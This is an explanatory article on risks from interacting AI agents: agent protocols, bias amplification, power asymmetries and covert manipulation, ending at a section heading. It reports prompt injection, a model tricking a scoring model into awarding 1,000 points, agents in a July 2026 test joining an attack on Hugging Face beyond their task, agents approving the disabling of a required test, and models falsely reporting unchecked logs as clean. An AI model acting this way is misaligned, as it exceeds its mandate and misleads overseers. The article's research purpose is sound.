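# Bias amplification, power asymmetries and covert manipulation in large populations of AI agents

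## Agents, the protocols that link them, and the three risks

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents increasingly deal with one another, negotiating prices, handing over tasks, passing on information and recommending products. Researchers in AI safety, economics and computer security are trying to find out whether these interactions cause harm that no single agent would cause alone. They suspect that the interactions may magnify bias, give lasting power to whoever has the better agents, and let agents steer one another unnoticed. They disagree about whether such harms come from the system of agents or from the models inside it, and the answer affects what developers should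 test and what governments should regulate.

### What an agent is

The word "agent" is older than language models. In computing, it covers any active software component with a function, even the controller of a heating system (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*). In the newer kind of agent, a language model chooses the steps as it goes, whereas in a conventional workflow a programmer fixes them in advance.

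*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) divides such an agent into a model, a memory, a set of tools, guardrails that enforce safety rules, and "design patterns" (the structure of its reasoning). Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, runs these parts in a loop. It sends the model the goal and the information gathered so far, and the model returns a next step, such as a web search. The orchestrator runs the search and adds the results to the model's next prompt. The loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent hits a limit.

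The principal's instructions, search results and messages from strangers all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell an order from a piece of information. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, which Wibowo and Polyzos describe as input that tricks a model into disregarding its original instructions. The effect can last if an agent keeps records between sessions, because it can store a false record that may shape a decision weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from.

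So far, agents do not bring their own goals to these dealings. Darius and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no existing software agent set its own goals without an overall goal from its developers. When two agents compete over a price, the conflict normally starts with their principals.

### When one agent's output becomes another's input

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose outputs become one another's inputs. The simplest difference from a single agent is that mistakes can pass from one agent to another. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may notice it. But if one agent misreads a delivery date, a second may book a plumber for that date and a third may pay the deposit, even though the second and third did their own jobs correctly.

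Messages can also change how an agent works. Many agents revise their plans in response to criticism, which generally improves the result when the criticism is sound. But a hostile critique can lead an agent to remove its own safety constraints. Wibowo and Polyzos give the example "This plan is too safe; be more aggressive". In a multi-agent system, the critic may be another agent acting for a different principal. How far such a message spreads depends on the topology, meaning which agents receive messages from which others. In a chain, the message has to pass through every link, while a coordinator that talks to all the other agents can spread it in one step.

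It also matters who designed the system. A company that builds a team of agents to write software chooses the members, assigns their roles, fixes the topology and can read every message. Wibowo and Polyzos call this a closed system under a unified control plane. An agent ecosystem is a large, open population of agents with different principals and no single designer. Its members may come from rival firms and may or may not run on the same model, and no one party can inspect or switch off all of them.

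Most of the experimental evidence comes from closed systems, although the worry is mostly about open ones. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Internet of Agents* that researchers mainly simulate multi-agent systems on single devices with hard-coded communication rules, while an open network would have to connect billions of agents that differ in computing power, location and purpose. Laboratory results may well carry over to such a network, but researchers still need to show that they do.

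### One purchase between two agents

Agents from different makers need a protocol, a set of shared rules for finding, identifying, addressing and paying one another. Suppose a man asks his agent to buy a washing machine for under $500 that fits a 60-centimetre gap and can arrive by Friday.

The agent first needs to know when he is at home and what measurements he once sent to a kitchen fitter. It can get this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. A small program called an MCP server provides access to his calendar, and another provides access to his email. Each server gives the agent a list of tools, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the server runs it, and the result goes back to the model. One request often sets off several such calls. The Agentic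 AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol, gives an example in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), in which a user who asks ChatGPT for help preparing a meeting may trigger calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

Next the agent has to find a seller. It can do this through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents that Google launched in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an agent publishes an "agent card", which lists its abilities and the address at which others can contact it. Any agent that reads the card can then send a task to the agent that published it, without a human go-between. The man's agent could read every card if there were five sellers, but with fifty thousand it needs a directory, which has to list its entries in some order. Wang and colleagues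 describe gateways that keep a register of agents, interpret each request, rank the candidates and return the most suitable. The ranking rules therefore help determine which sellers get the business.

The man's agent should also check that a card comes from the shop it names. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, which carry a cryptographic signature that other agents can verify. The shop also needs to verify the buyer's agent, because fraudsters use automated browsers too. Systems such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol let the buyer's agent sign its requests. A signature shows where a message came from, but not whether the sender is being honest.

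The buyer's agent then sends the seller's agent a task with the dimensions, the date and perhaps a price. The seller's agent answers with an offer or a question, and the exchange continues until they agree or one of them breaks off. Under A2A, agents on different platforms can delegate work and coordinate without sharing internal memory, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The buyer's agent therefore need not reveal that he would pay the full $500, but the seller's agent can withhold information too, and the buyer's agent has only its messages to judge it by.

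Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which handles payment authorisation while the shopping and merchant agents settle product, price and delivery over A2A. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for checkout, can use AP2 to capture cryptographic evidence that the user consented to the purchase. If the man later disputes the charge, the shop can produce that evidence, but it doesn't show whether he got a good washing machine at a fair price.

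One alternative to A2A is the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project that aims for an open network without a central authority over identity. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name that leads to a published document with the agent's public keys, so a stranger can verify the agent directly. Two agents that share no message format can negotiate one in natural language and then use it. Because ANP leaves more for agents to settle between themselves than A2A does, it is more flexible and probably harder for an outsider to monitor.

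### How much of this is in use

Agents now use tools on a very large scale. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but tool calls have grown too. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that by August 2026 ChatGPT users were triggering 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, though it gives no absolute number.

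Traffic between agents is harder to measure. In April, the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A and more than 60 supporting AP2, but an organisation can support a standard and send very few messages over it. Huawei does use A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its operating system, to the agents inside other companies' apps. The Agentic AI Foundation also lists production use in supply chains and financial services.

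AI agents still do very little shopping, though it is a common example of their use. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites *New York Times* figures showing that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, about one two-thousandth of its $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts the agents' share of transactions over the period below 1%. The agents' poor performance may be part of the reason. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

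On the network of Forter, a fraud-prevention company, agents placed 197 times as many orders that week as in the previous year's peak season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). Forter sells services to shops that expect such customers, and it does not publish the number it started from. Its breakdown of the orders is more useful than the growth figure. In the week of 23 November, agents placed 80% of their orders through shops' ordinary web pages, filling in the forms as a person would, and 20% through a commerce protocol. In early September, the web pages had accounted for 15%. Much of the increase followed the arrival of Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September and that was placing 53% of all agent orders on the network by late November. Agents from Meta, xAI and OpenAI together placed 92%.

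So the washing machine purchase, with an agent on each side, shows what the protocols make possible more than what usually happens. Most shopping agents still deal with a web page. This is also why much of the evidence about bargaining between agents comes from experiments, with few records from real markets.

### Bias, power and covert manipulation

"Bias" has two meanings in this research. Statistical bias is a preference among equivalent options, as when an agent compares ten identical phone chargers and keeps choosing the first on the list. That preference may harm nobody until sellers learn how to get their products listed first. Social bias is unfair treatment of a group, as when a letting agency's software scores applicants lower because their names sound foreign. Experiments measure both, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other.

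An agent's individual bias is the preference it has before it interacts with others, and a group's collective bias is the preference that shows in its outcomes. Bias amplification means that the group's final output is more biased than the individual agents, or than the first step of the process. For example, if one agent scores rental applicants with foreign names slightly lower, a second summarises its notes and a third rejects the applicants with the weakest summaries, a small difference in scores can become a large difference in who gets a flat.

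To detect amplification, researchers compare the group with a single-agent baseline, the result when one agent does the same task alone. But a group can be far more biased than its members even when no agent influences another. If 101 agents vote independently, and each has a 55% chance of choosing option A over an identical option B, the majority will favour A about 84% of the time. With 1,001 agents, it will do so more than 99% of the time. Researchers who find amplification therefore still have to establish whether the agents changed one another's choices or the voting rule alone produced the effect.

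A power asymmetry is a lasting difference in the ability of agents, or of their principals, to shape outcomes in their own favour. For example, a household is on the weaker side of a power asymmetry if its cheap agent pays an airline's better agent a few dollars too much on every flight for years. A single bad bargain would not count. The difference could come from a stronger model, better data, a favourable place in a directory or ownership of the marketplace, and each of these would call for a different remedy.

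Covert manipulation is influence on an agent that neither it nor its principal recognises and that the principal would reject if they recognised it. For example, a hotel might add a sentence to its description that is worded to make language models rank the hotel higher. A traveller's agent then recommends the hotel, and the traveller sees an ordinary recommendation. A discount offered openly also influences the agent, but the traveller can see the reason and may well approve of it. To apply this definition, researchers usually have to infer from the agent's instructions what the principal would reject.

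### Systemic risk and emergence

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where, as Darius and colleagues recall, it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. A bank that fails cannot repay other banks, which may then fail too. Banks that owe each other nothing can also fail together if they hold the same assets, because a forced sale by one lowers the price for all. In a wider sense, systemic risk is the risk of harm to a large part of a market or society that spreads through the links between its parts. Harm to one traveller is a consumer problem rather than a systemic risk. (The EU's AI Act uses a narrower legal definition tied to the most capable general-purpose models.) Both financial mechanisms probably have counterparts among agents. Errors can pass along a chain of messages, and agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake at once.

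Systemic harm can be sudden or gradual. Darius and colleagues give the examples of a blackout in an AI-run electricity grid and the growth of polarisation on social media. Most of what people fear from biased or manipulative agents is gradual, which makes it easier to miss. Systemic risks differ from model-level risks, which developers can find and reduce by testing and changing one model.

People who consider the risks systemic often call them emergent. In the weak sense of that word, a group's behaviour is emergent if it arises from interaction. In the strong sense, which Darius and colleagues adopt, it also cannot be deduced or explained from the behaviour of the individual components.

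A 2011 pricing accident on Amazon shows the difference between weak and strong emergence. Two booksellers used software to price the same book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round, until the book cost more than $23 million. The price was emergent in the weak sense, because neither program would have reached it alone, but not in the strong sense, because anyone who knew both rules could have calculated it.

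Nobody has written down the rules that govern a language model's behaviour, so researchers have only samples of that behaviour to work from. Much of the dispute over emergence is about whether measurements of single agents are enough to predict how a group will behave, which has to be tested by experiment.

Scale, autonomy and protocol design could each feed all three risks. In a larger population, a bias in one popular model affects more decisions, a small bargaining advantage applies to more deals, and one planted sentence reaches more readers. Autonomy removes the person who might have noticed an odd shortlist, a price that was always slightly high or a recommendation made without good reason. Protocols affect the order in which options appear and how easily new agents are considered, and some experimental evidence shows that they favour certain agents. They can also help, since a signed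 message is easier to trace to its sender, though its free text can still carry a hidden instruction.

There are three competing views of where the risks come from. The first is that they arise from interaction, so agents that each pass every test alone can still do harm together. The second is that they come from tendencies of single models, which developers can measure and correct before any agent interacts with another. The third is that they depend mainly on who owns and runs the agents, because the same software can serve or exploit people according to whose goals it pursues.

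## The view that the risks arise from interaction

People who hold this view want developers to correct the faults in individual models. But they doubt that this will be enough, because a regulator who examined models one at a time could approve every part of a harmful system.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the view. The 44 researchers, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. The worry has since reached a wider public. After a group of OpenAI agents went rogue in 2026, Morris's *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) called such groups a new threat to governance.

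### From safe agents to an unsafe group

The argument begins with cases where each agent does its job properly but the group still fails. Hammond and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to drive by the customs of different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Either driver would have done well among drivers trained on the same customs. The experiment is small, and anyone who knew both customs could have predicted the result, but someone who tested only one of the drivers would have had no reason to expect it.

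Agents that serve their principals faithfully can still cause harm collectively. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town, let its user decide in the evening and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if thousands of assistants do it, the restaurants fill up with bookings that will mostly be cancelled. Researchers call an agent "aligned" if it acts on its principal's values and preferences. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes", because alignment doesn't ensure that agents can cooperate with one another.

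Feedback occurs when a system's output returns as part of its input. An error in a feedback loop can shrink or grow with each round. After ten rounds, about a third of the error remains if each round multiplies it by 0.9, but it grows to 2.6 times its original size if each round multiplies it by 1.1. For the two booksellers on Amazon, the factor was about 1.27. A test of one model can measure the initial error, but the factor depends on how the other agents respond. Using J. Fromm's classification of emergence, Darius and colleagues expect a group to settle if some of its feedback reinforces a trend and some dampens it, and to be unstable if all of it reinforces the trend.

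One real case is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same hour the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash therefore supports the limited claim that interacting programs can enlarge a disturbance that started elsewhere.

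Errors can also build up along a chain with no loop in it. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote every article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A steady loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, which an editor might tolerate once, would be enough to produce that fall. However, the experiment measured lost facts, not prejudice, and a developer could estimate the loss per step by testing one model on one rewrite. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish emergent behaviour from mere accumulation.

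Harm that builds up in this way may not be caused by any one party. In law, liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent could have foreseen the harm, both may escape liability. If several agents contributed, a court must also divide the responsibility. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. This could help when responsibility is hard to divide, but not when no one is liable.

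German petrol stations show how this might look in practice. From 2017, many of them adopted algorithms that set prices from past sales data, competitors' behaviour and the weather. Hammond and colleagues recount a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The algorithms had apparently learned to keep prices high without any agreement between the owners. This is probably the best evidence for the view, because it comes from a real market, though the algorithms were much simpler than language-model agents.

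The last step in the argument is the claim that tests of a single model miss such effects. In another experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a small model, Llama 2 7B, first learned from 120 invented documents how people trick language models with planted instructions. It then had to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. It never tried a trick when it expected a human to do the scoring, but it tried one in 4% of cases when it expected another model to do so, and it got the scorer to award 1,000 points on a scale that ended at 10. A test with a human partner would have found nothing wrong. But a developer could have found the fault without a second agent by telling the model that another model would score its reviews. The experiment shows that single-model tests can be too narrow, but the view depends on a stronger claim.

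### How the failures connect to bias, power and manipulation

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to reach it together, as the two drivers did. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them and no worse for the rest. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as the petrol stations did.

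Bias and manipulation can arise through seven mechanisms, or "risk factors": information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

Network effects matter most for bias. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so many agents that look independent may share one model and its biases. Agents can also change the structure of their network. If they prefer to deal with other agents because these answer faster or cost less, some agents may become more central than anyone intended, which would shift power towards their owners.

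Information asymmetries let one side of a deal exploit the other. The seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not, which gives sellers a reason to deceive and makes it hard for honest ones to prove their honesty. Hammond and colleagues point out that better models may not solve this, because the problem comes from the parties' incentives and not from a lack of skill. They also fear "agentic inequality", in which people with stronger agents, or more of them, out-negotiate everyone else. This inequality could grow as performance comes to depend more on how much computing power a user pays for on each task. An agent that can commit itself to carrying out a threat has a further advantage, because the other side has to take the threat seriously.

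The security factor covers attacks that combine several agents. The report describes work by Jones and colleagues, who split the job of writing vulnerable computer code between Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but cautious, and a weaker Llama model. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. However, the researchers had already disabled the weaker model's safeguards, so the experiment did not combine two safe models. A human attacker also has to plan how to divide the work.

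Emergent agency, in which a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has, is the most speculative factor. A termite colony, for example, builds a mound that no termite could build alone. Hammond and colleagues said in February 2025 that they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced agents, let alone one that posed an obvious risk.

The list also excludes every risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. It is therefore a good guide to what interaction might add, but it can't show how much of the total harm comes from interaction.

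### One label for a person

Darius and colleagues list 17 systemic risks in seven groups. One is "power imbalance", in which a few agents control many through communication. They base it partly on experiments in which a minority changed a whole population's naming convention. They draw other risks from two scenarios they constructed, about an electricity grid and a welfare state. Bias, power and covert influence all appear in the welfare scenario.

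Suppose public authorities and citizens both use agents. The authorities' agents check applications, pay benefits and look for fraud, while citizens' agents file claims. A woman applies for a housing allowance. The authority's agent is not allowed to consider her ethnicity, but it can consider her postcode and education, which together may reveal much the same thing. It rates her "high risk" based on this information. Lawyers and computer scientists call this proxy discrimination.

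The rating then goes to the employment service and the tax office, whose agents receive the label without the data or the model behind it and treat it as a fact about her, like her age. These agents have also learned from similar data, so they tend to reach the same verdict, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation. If three agents were each wrong about an innocent person one time in ten, all three would flag her one time in a thousand if they judged independently, but one time in ten if the second and third copied the first. Her file would look just as convincing with copied verdicts as with independent ones.

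The authorities now start to allocate resources based on the label. They inspect people like her more often, find more irregularities as a result, and count the findings as proof that the label was right. She may stop applying for some benefits, which the system may treat as a fall in need, so budgets shrink. Her agent may learn to phrase requests cautiously, which other agents may flag as suspicious. Eventually citizens lose trust in the authorities, and some withdraw or let their agents withdraw for them.

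Bias amplification happens here when one skewed rating becomes a label that every office shares. The power asymmetry is that the woman can't trace or contest a judgement when each office's decision refers back to an earlier one. Unlike wealthier citizens, people who depend on public services can't keep their agents apart from other data about them. Covert manipulation is harder to spot because nobody sets out to deceive the tax office. Yet the label influences the office's agent in a way the office does not recognise, and the office would presumably reject that influence if it knew the label rested on a postcode. This meets the definition of covert manipulation, which does not require intent.

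Nobody has observed this chain of events. Darius and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no welfare system yet used multi-agent systems of adaptive agents, and they do not claim the harm is inevitable. They extrapolate from simpler software, mainly SyRI, a Dutch system that combined administrative data to detect welfare and tax fraud. The authorities used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods, could pass its risk ratings to other agencies and did not tell the people concerned.

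SyRI makes the early stages of the scenario believable, but it also weakens the case that the risks arise from interaction, since it harmed people without any society of agents. The scenario's first error is likewise a fault in one model, and a fairness test might catch it. Interaction adds a further problem, because several offices count one judgement as several. They would do this with an honest mistake as easily as with a prejudice, so a fairer first model would reduce the problem without removing it.

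### Fifteen simulated risks

Controlled experiments can go further than scenarios. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 15 risks, each in its own simulation with a set task, fixed rules and a measure of failure that did not depend on the agents' own reports. They group the risks into exploitation of incentives, poor collective judgement, failure to adapt to changing conditions, and other risks, including hidden messages and changes in meaning as agents pass information on.

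In one simulation relevant to power asymmetries, several agents competed for a small supply of cheap computing time and could pay a "guarantee" fee to change the order of the queue. The researchers varied the fee and recorded how often a few agents captured the cheap supply while others waited, paid more or left jobs unfinished. They found that two agents could come to favour each other and delay the rest without explicit agreement. Sellers in simulated markets likewise drifted towards high prices.

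The simulations of collective judgement relate more closely to bias. In one, agents deliberated in front of the whole group, with a moderator who initially opposed the majority. The majority still tended to prevail after repeated rounds, even against expert opinion. In another, the researchers marked one agent as an authority, and downstream agents dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of the authority's plan. Other simulations involve manipulation. For example, an agent with private information can omit or invent details in its report, and other agents then act on the report in good faith.

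Huang and colleagues found such failures frequently, across repeated trials and many conditions. They conclude that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these failures. In the settings with scarce resources, even explicit warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed when the rules of the environment still rewarded that behavior. But a warning in the instructions is a weak safeguard, and retraining the model might do more.

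To find causes, the researchers kept the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and changed only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom or whether one agent carried a mark of authority. If a failure appears with the mark and disappears without it, the mark is the likely cause. Because this method compares one group with another, it can show that the form of interaction matters, but not, by itself, that a lone agent would be free of the failure. An agent working alone might defer just as readily to a line in its prompt such as "the senior engineer prefers plan A".

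For some of the 15 risks, such as collusion between sellers, a comparison with one agent makes little sense because a single seller has nobody to collude with. In these cases, the nearest substitute is one agent facing a scripted rival.

### When good behaviour is a disadvantage

Even a perfect test of every agent on sale would not show what happens once the agents compete. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates this with a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep going and return with a catch. The ninety have nothing to sell, so fewer captains may turn back the next time.

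An agent that refuses to mislead a customer could lose business to a less careful one. Hammond and colleagues call this selection pressure. Users and developers keep the agents that get results, so the population changes even if no single agent does. Among people, law and reputation make restraint less of a disadvantage. Bariach and Law think agents lack such protections, and they compare the situation to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people live in constant strife because no common power restrains them.

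They use "unruly swarms" for populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the alignment of individual agents. They expect such swarms for two reasons: agents that are each aligned may still not act as an aligned group, and any real environment will also contain agents with other values or none. They still consider training safe agents essential, but want equal investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

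The fishing story supports only the second reason. The trouble starts with ten captains who ignore a warning, and a harbourmaster could identify and fine them. The story is therefore a good argument for enforcement but a weak one for the claim that well-behaved agents produce bad outcomes together.

An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, also in the report by Hammond and colleagues, suggests that competition doesn't reduce cooperation equally in every model. Populations of agents repeatedly chose between selfishness and cooperation, and each generation could inherit the successful strategies of the last. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. But each population ran on one model, so the experiment didn't test the case that most worries Bariach and Law, in which restrained agents have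 to compete with unrestrained ones.

### What the view must show

To show that interaction itself creates a risk, researchers need to find an effect in the group that is absent from properly tested single agents. Each single agent should have the same information and as many attempts as the group. It should also receive the kinds of messages that other agents would send, because a test without them could miss tendencies the model already has. If the agent accepts an inflated price from a scripted rival, for example, that tendency is already in the model, and its developer can find it by testing the model alone.

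Researchers also have to subtract the effect the arrangement would have if each agent behaved as it does alone, such as the extra bias from a majority vote or the extra facts lost when a text is rewritten eight times instead of once. Only the remaining effect shows that the agents changed one another's behaviour.

A weaker form of the view could hold even if no such effect were found. A developer can test a model against realistic messages only if it knows what other companies' agents will send. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to coordinate their safety tests and that commercial secrecy could stop them. A fault that could in principle be found in a single model might then go unnoticed until the agents interacted. This would be a good reason to test agents together, though the fix might still be a change to the model.

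## The view that the risks can be traced to single models

People who hold this view see a group failure as one model's tendency, repeated many times. Suppose a travel company runs two hundred booking agents on the same model, and the model tends to drop its own estimate of a fare when another agent states a different one. One wrong fare could then spread through the whole company. The developer could have found the cause by showing a single copy of the model one wrong fare, even though the problem would look like a failure of the group.

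An incident in July 2026 is probably the best real example. During a cybersecurity test, agents from OpenAI found a way to communicate with one another. They then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that this went beyond their task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR attributed the agents' participation partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

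A single agent can show an inclination like this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a test for unwanted contact between agents. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task with no internet connection and left a simulated message board within its reach. The board already held messages urging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access, so the test needed no second agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none of them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages are little guide to ordinary use. But both models faced the same board, so the difference in their results must come from the models.

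### Conformity, bargaining and persuadability

On this view, each of the three risks can be traced to a trait of single models. Bias amplification would come from conformity, the tendency to adopt other agents' answers. Power asymmetries would come from differences in bargaining skill, including the ability to hold firm under pressure. Covert manipulation would depend on persuadability, or how easily a message changes what an agent believes or does.

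Tests of conformity usually follow the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, replaced the lines with missing words. They asked six current models to complete each of ten sentences 100 times, including one about the "____ destruction of the rainforest". GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word for the rainforest was "relentless". In another 100 trials, the model chose between two of its own frequent words and two fillers. It then chose again after reading the answers of one, two, five or ten invented participants, who had all picked the less frequent of its two words from the trials it did alone.

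One participant raised that word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. With ten, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the participants chose a word the model had never produced, the shift was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and zero if it was not. The case with two of the model's own words is a fairly good analogue of bias amplification, because both words were acceptable and the participants only changed how often the model chose each. A choice between two similar tenants may work in the same way, but nobody has shown that it does, and ten vocabulary questions are a narrow basis for predicting decisions about housing or loans.

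Models also abandon correct answers when their peers agree on a wrong one. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models. Each model answered alone and then again after being told that four peers agreed on a wrong answer. The models switched to the peers' answer on 22.8% of the general-knowledge questions they had first answered correctly, and on 71.0% of short factual questions without answer options. Some of the first answers were lucky guesses, but even when models had kept their general-knowledge answers against one wrong peer, they switched 14.7% of the time against four.

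For this view, the differences between models matter more than the average rate of conformity. On the general-knowledge questions, conformity ranged from 1.8% in one model to 83.7% in another. The number of parameters didn't predict how much a model conformed, though models that knew more tended to conform less. A company that built its agents on the models that conformed least would presumably get a very different group from one that chose the models that conformed most.

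Wu and colleagues built a bargaining benchmark that treats teamwork as an ability of a single model. The model under test works with a teammate that follows a branching script of fixed lines. Other language models classify each message from the tested model to select the teammate's next line. Every tested model therefore faces much the same pressure. Its score counts only tasks it can solve alone when it has all the facts.

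In one task, two groups of campers divide food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth a combined 39 points. The other group's leader threatened to walk away, and Opus accepted one worth 37. Across such tasks, five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split every time when working alone. They accepted a weaker offer in 6% of runs with an ordinary teammate and in 81% with a pushy one.

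A rival's agent could exploit this readiness to give in. However, the models were told to seek the highest combined score, and the deals they accepted still kept 95% of the best combined value on average. An agent told to get the lowest price for its principal might hold out longer. The tasks therefore measure yielding under pressure, but not how much money a principal would lose through it.

The evidence on persuadability is more scattered. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested six models, including small and older ones, in multi-turn persuasive conversations and found that their resistance varied widely. Training against persuasion brought GPT-4o-mini to 98.6% robustness and raised Mistral 7B from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%. For current models, the nearest measure is resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan, a testing company,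 estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on.

### The strict version and the wider version

The view comes in two versions. On the strict version, developers only need to test a model alone, with no history and no messages from other agents. A model that refuses a dangerous request from one user should also refuse it in a group. On the wider version, developers also have to measure how the model responds to what others say and do, but they can script the others' behavior, as Asch did with actors in his conformity experiments.

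Experiments count against the strict version of this view. In a software task by Wu and colleagues, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when four, eight or sixteen backed the request. With one requester and fifteen neutral teammates, Opus approved in 8%, so it was responding to the support rather than the size of the team. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved. A test without teammates would have missed much of the weakness in Opus, but a test with scripted teammates revealed it and distinguished Opus from the other three models.

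Models also failed when they had too much to review. The model had to check its teammates' test logs, one of which had incriminating entries deleted. In control runs, flagship models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log. But in 74% of runs with sixteen teammates, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 opened only some of the logs and then falsely reported that all of them were clean. This never happened with four teammates or fewer.

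Ordinary ability tests cannot replace direct measurements of conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity of 64% for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in its set, 79% for the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. It concludes that researchers must measure each model's conformity in the specific social setting they care about.

That conclusion also makes the wider version harder to carry out, because the setting changes the result. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label. The rate fell to 4.2% when the prompt placed the model in "Group Blue" and the peers in "Group Green", although the colours meant nothing. It rose to 16.4% when everyone was in Group Blue. Asking the models to reason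 step by step halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7%. The subject also matters. The model that was steadiest on both of Hussain and Nielbo's multiple-choice sets still gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on the open factual questions.

A single conformity score for a model would be misleading. A developer would need a profile covering different subjects, labels and numbers of peers, and even that might be incomplete. *CONCAT* (2026) objects that existing studies mostly show models a unanimous group or a controlled opposition, while agents in real systems receive a mixture of right and wrong answers. Even small variations in the group have given conflicting results. Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter in a wrong majority reduced conformity, but Soffer and colleagues found that a dissenter with the same label as the majority made no difference.

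The wider version is useful only if a manageable set of scripts covers most of the relevant behavior of other agents. If the scripts had to reproduce everything other agents might do, including their reactions to the tested model, the single-model test would in effect be a group test.

### Why developers would want it to be true

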